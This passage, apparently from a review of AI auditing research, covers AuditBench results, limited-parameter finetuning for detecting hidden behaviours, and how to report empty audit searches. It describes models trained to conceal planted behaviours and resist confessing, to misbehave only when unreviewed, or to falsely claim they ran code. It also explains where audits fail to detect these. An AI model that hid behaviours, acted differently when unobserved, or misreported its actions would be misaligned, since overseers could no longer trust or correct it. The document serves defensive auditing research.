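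The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the more effective training against confession. On these, the success rate averaged 22% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

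The investigator reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary responses, such as flattery. It did much worse when a behaviour depended on a detail that few people would think to mention. For instance, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally, and the investigator rarely discovered this through chat. It succeeded far more often with a tool that made the target write the user's side of the conversation, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, both of which had received the less effective training against confession.

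Some tools drew investigators' attention to the wrong things. Investigators with access to conversations collected by Petri, another auditing tool, succeeded in only 30.9% of runs. Those that read Petri's summaries tested the target about a third as often as the chat-only investigator, and many followed false leads, such as a supposed desire for self-preservation.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If a search would find it 35.5% of the time and never raised a false alarm, an unsuccessful search would lower that chance only to 6.7%. Repeating the search may not help much, because the same investigator tends to miss the same things. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Every model in the benchmark had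 a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

### Methods that don't need the right prompt

An auditor can examine a model's internal activity instead of searching for a prompt that triggers the behaviour. In AuditBench, tools that read or changed this activity helped with some of the easier models, but on average they made the investigator slightly less successful on models with the more effective training against confessing.

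*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. The auditor trains the model on a few hundred blatant examples but updates only a random subset of the trainable parameters, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already behaves this way in some narrow context tends to learn to do it generally before a model that doesn't. This difference disappears if all the parameters can change, because both models learn the behaviour, or if too few can change, because neither model learns it.

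The researchers first trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the response. One, for example, left out obvious risks. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but limited training distinguished all five. Limited training also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours.

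The results were similar for a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it hadn't. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search had not found.

This method requires permission to train the model. It also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, so it may miss a problem that nobody has imagined. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it raises false alarms or misses real behaviours. A positive result is a reason to keep searching, but it doesn't show which inputs trigger the behaviour.

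### What should a report of an empty search contain?

If an audit finds nothing, its report should let readers work out what the audit could have missed. It should state the model version, the scoring rule, the input distribution, the regions covered and how the auditor defined them, the number of queries in each region, and the smallest failure rate or difference that the audit would probably have detected.

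The report on the two-stage audit might state that the auditor made 10 queries in each of 64 regions of equal prevalence, stopped testing the 52 that showed no failures, and made about 105 more queries in each of the other 12. It should add that a region with a 12% failure rate had a 64% chance of being reported, and that only regions with failure rates of about 16% or more had at least an 80% chance.

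The last two figures must cover the whole procedure. If the auditor calculated power from the second stage alone, they would report a roughly 90% chance of detecting the region with the 12% failure rate, ignoring the 28% of audits that drop that region after the first stage. Repantis and colleagues gave similar figures for JANUS, so readers can tell that its two empty results were weak evidence.

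If the auditor found no failures, the report should give an upper bound on the failure rate, not a rate of zero. Kim and colleagues reported a 99% confidence interval of zero to 0.00053% for combinations of model and template with no failures in a million samples. Such a bound applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled. Even a formal pass in an adaptive audit, such as rejecting the null hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues' auditor, shows only that the search strategy did not settle on a failing region.
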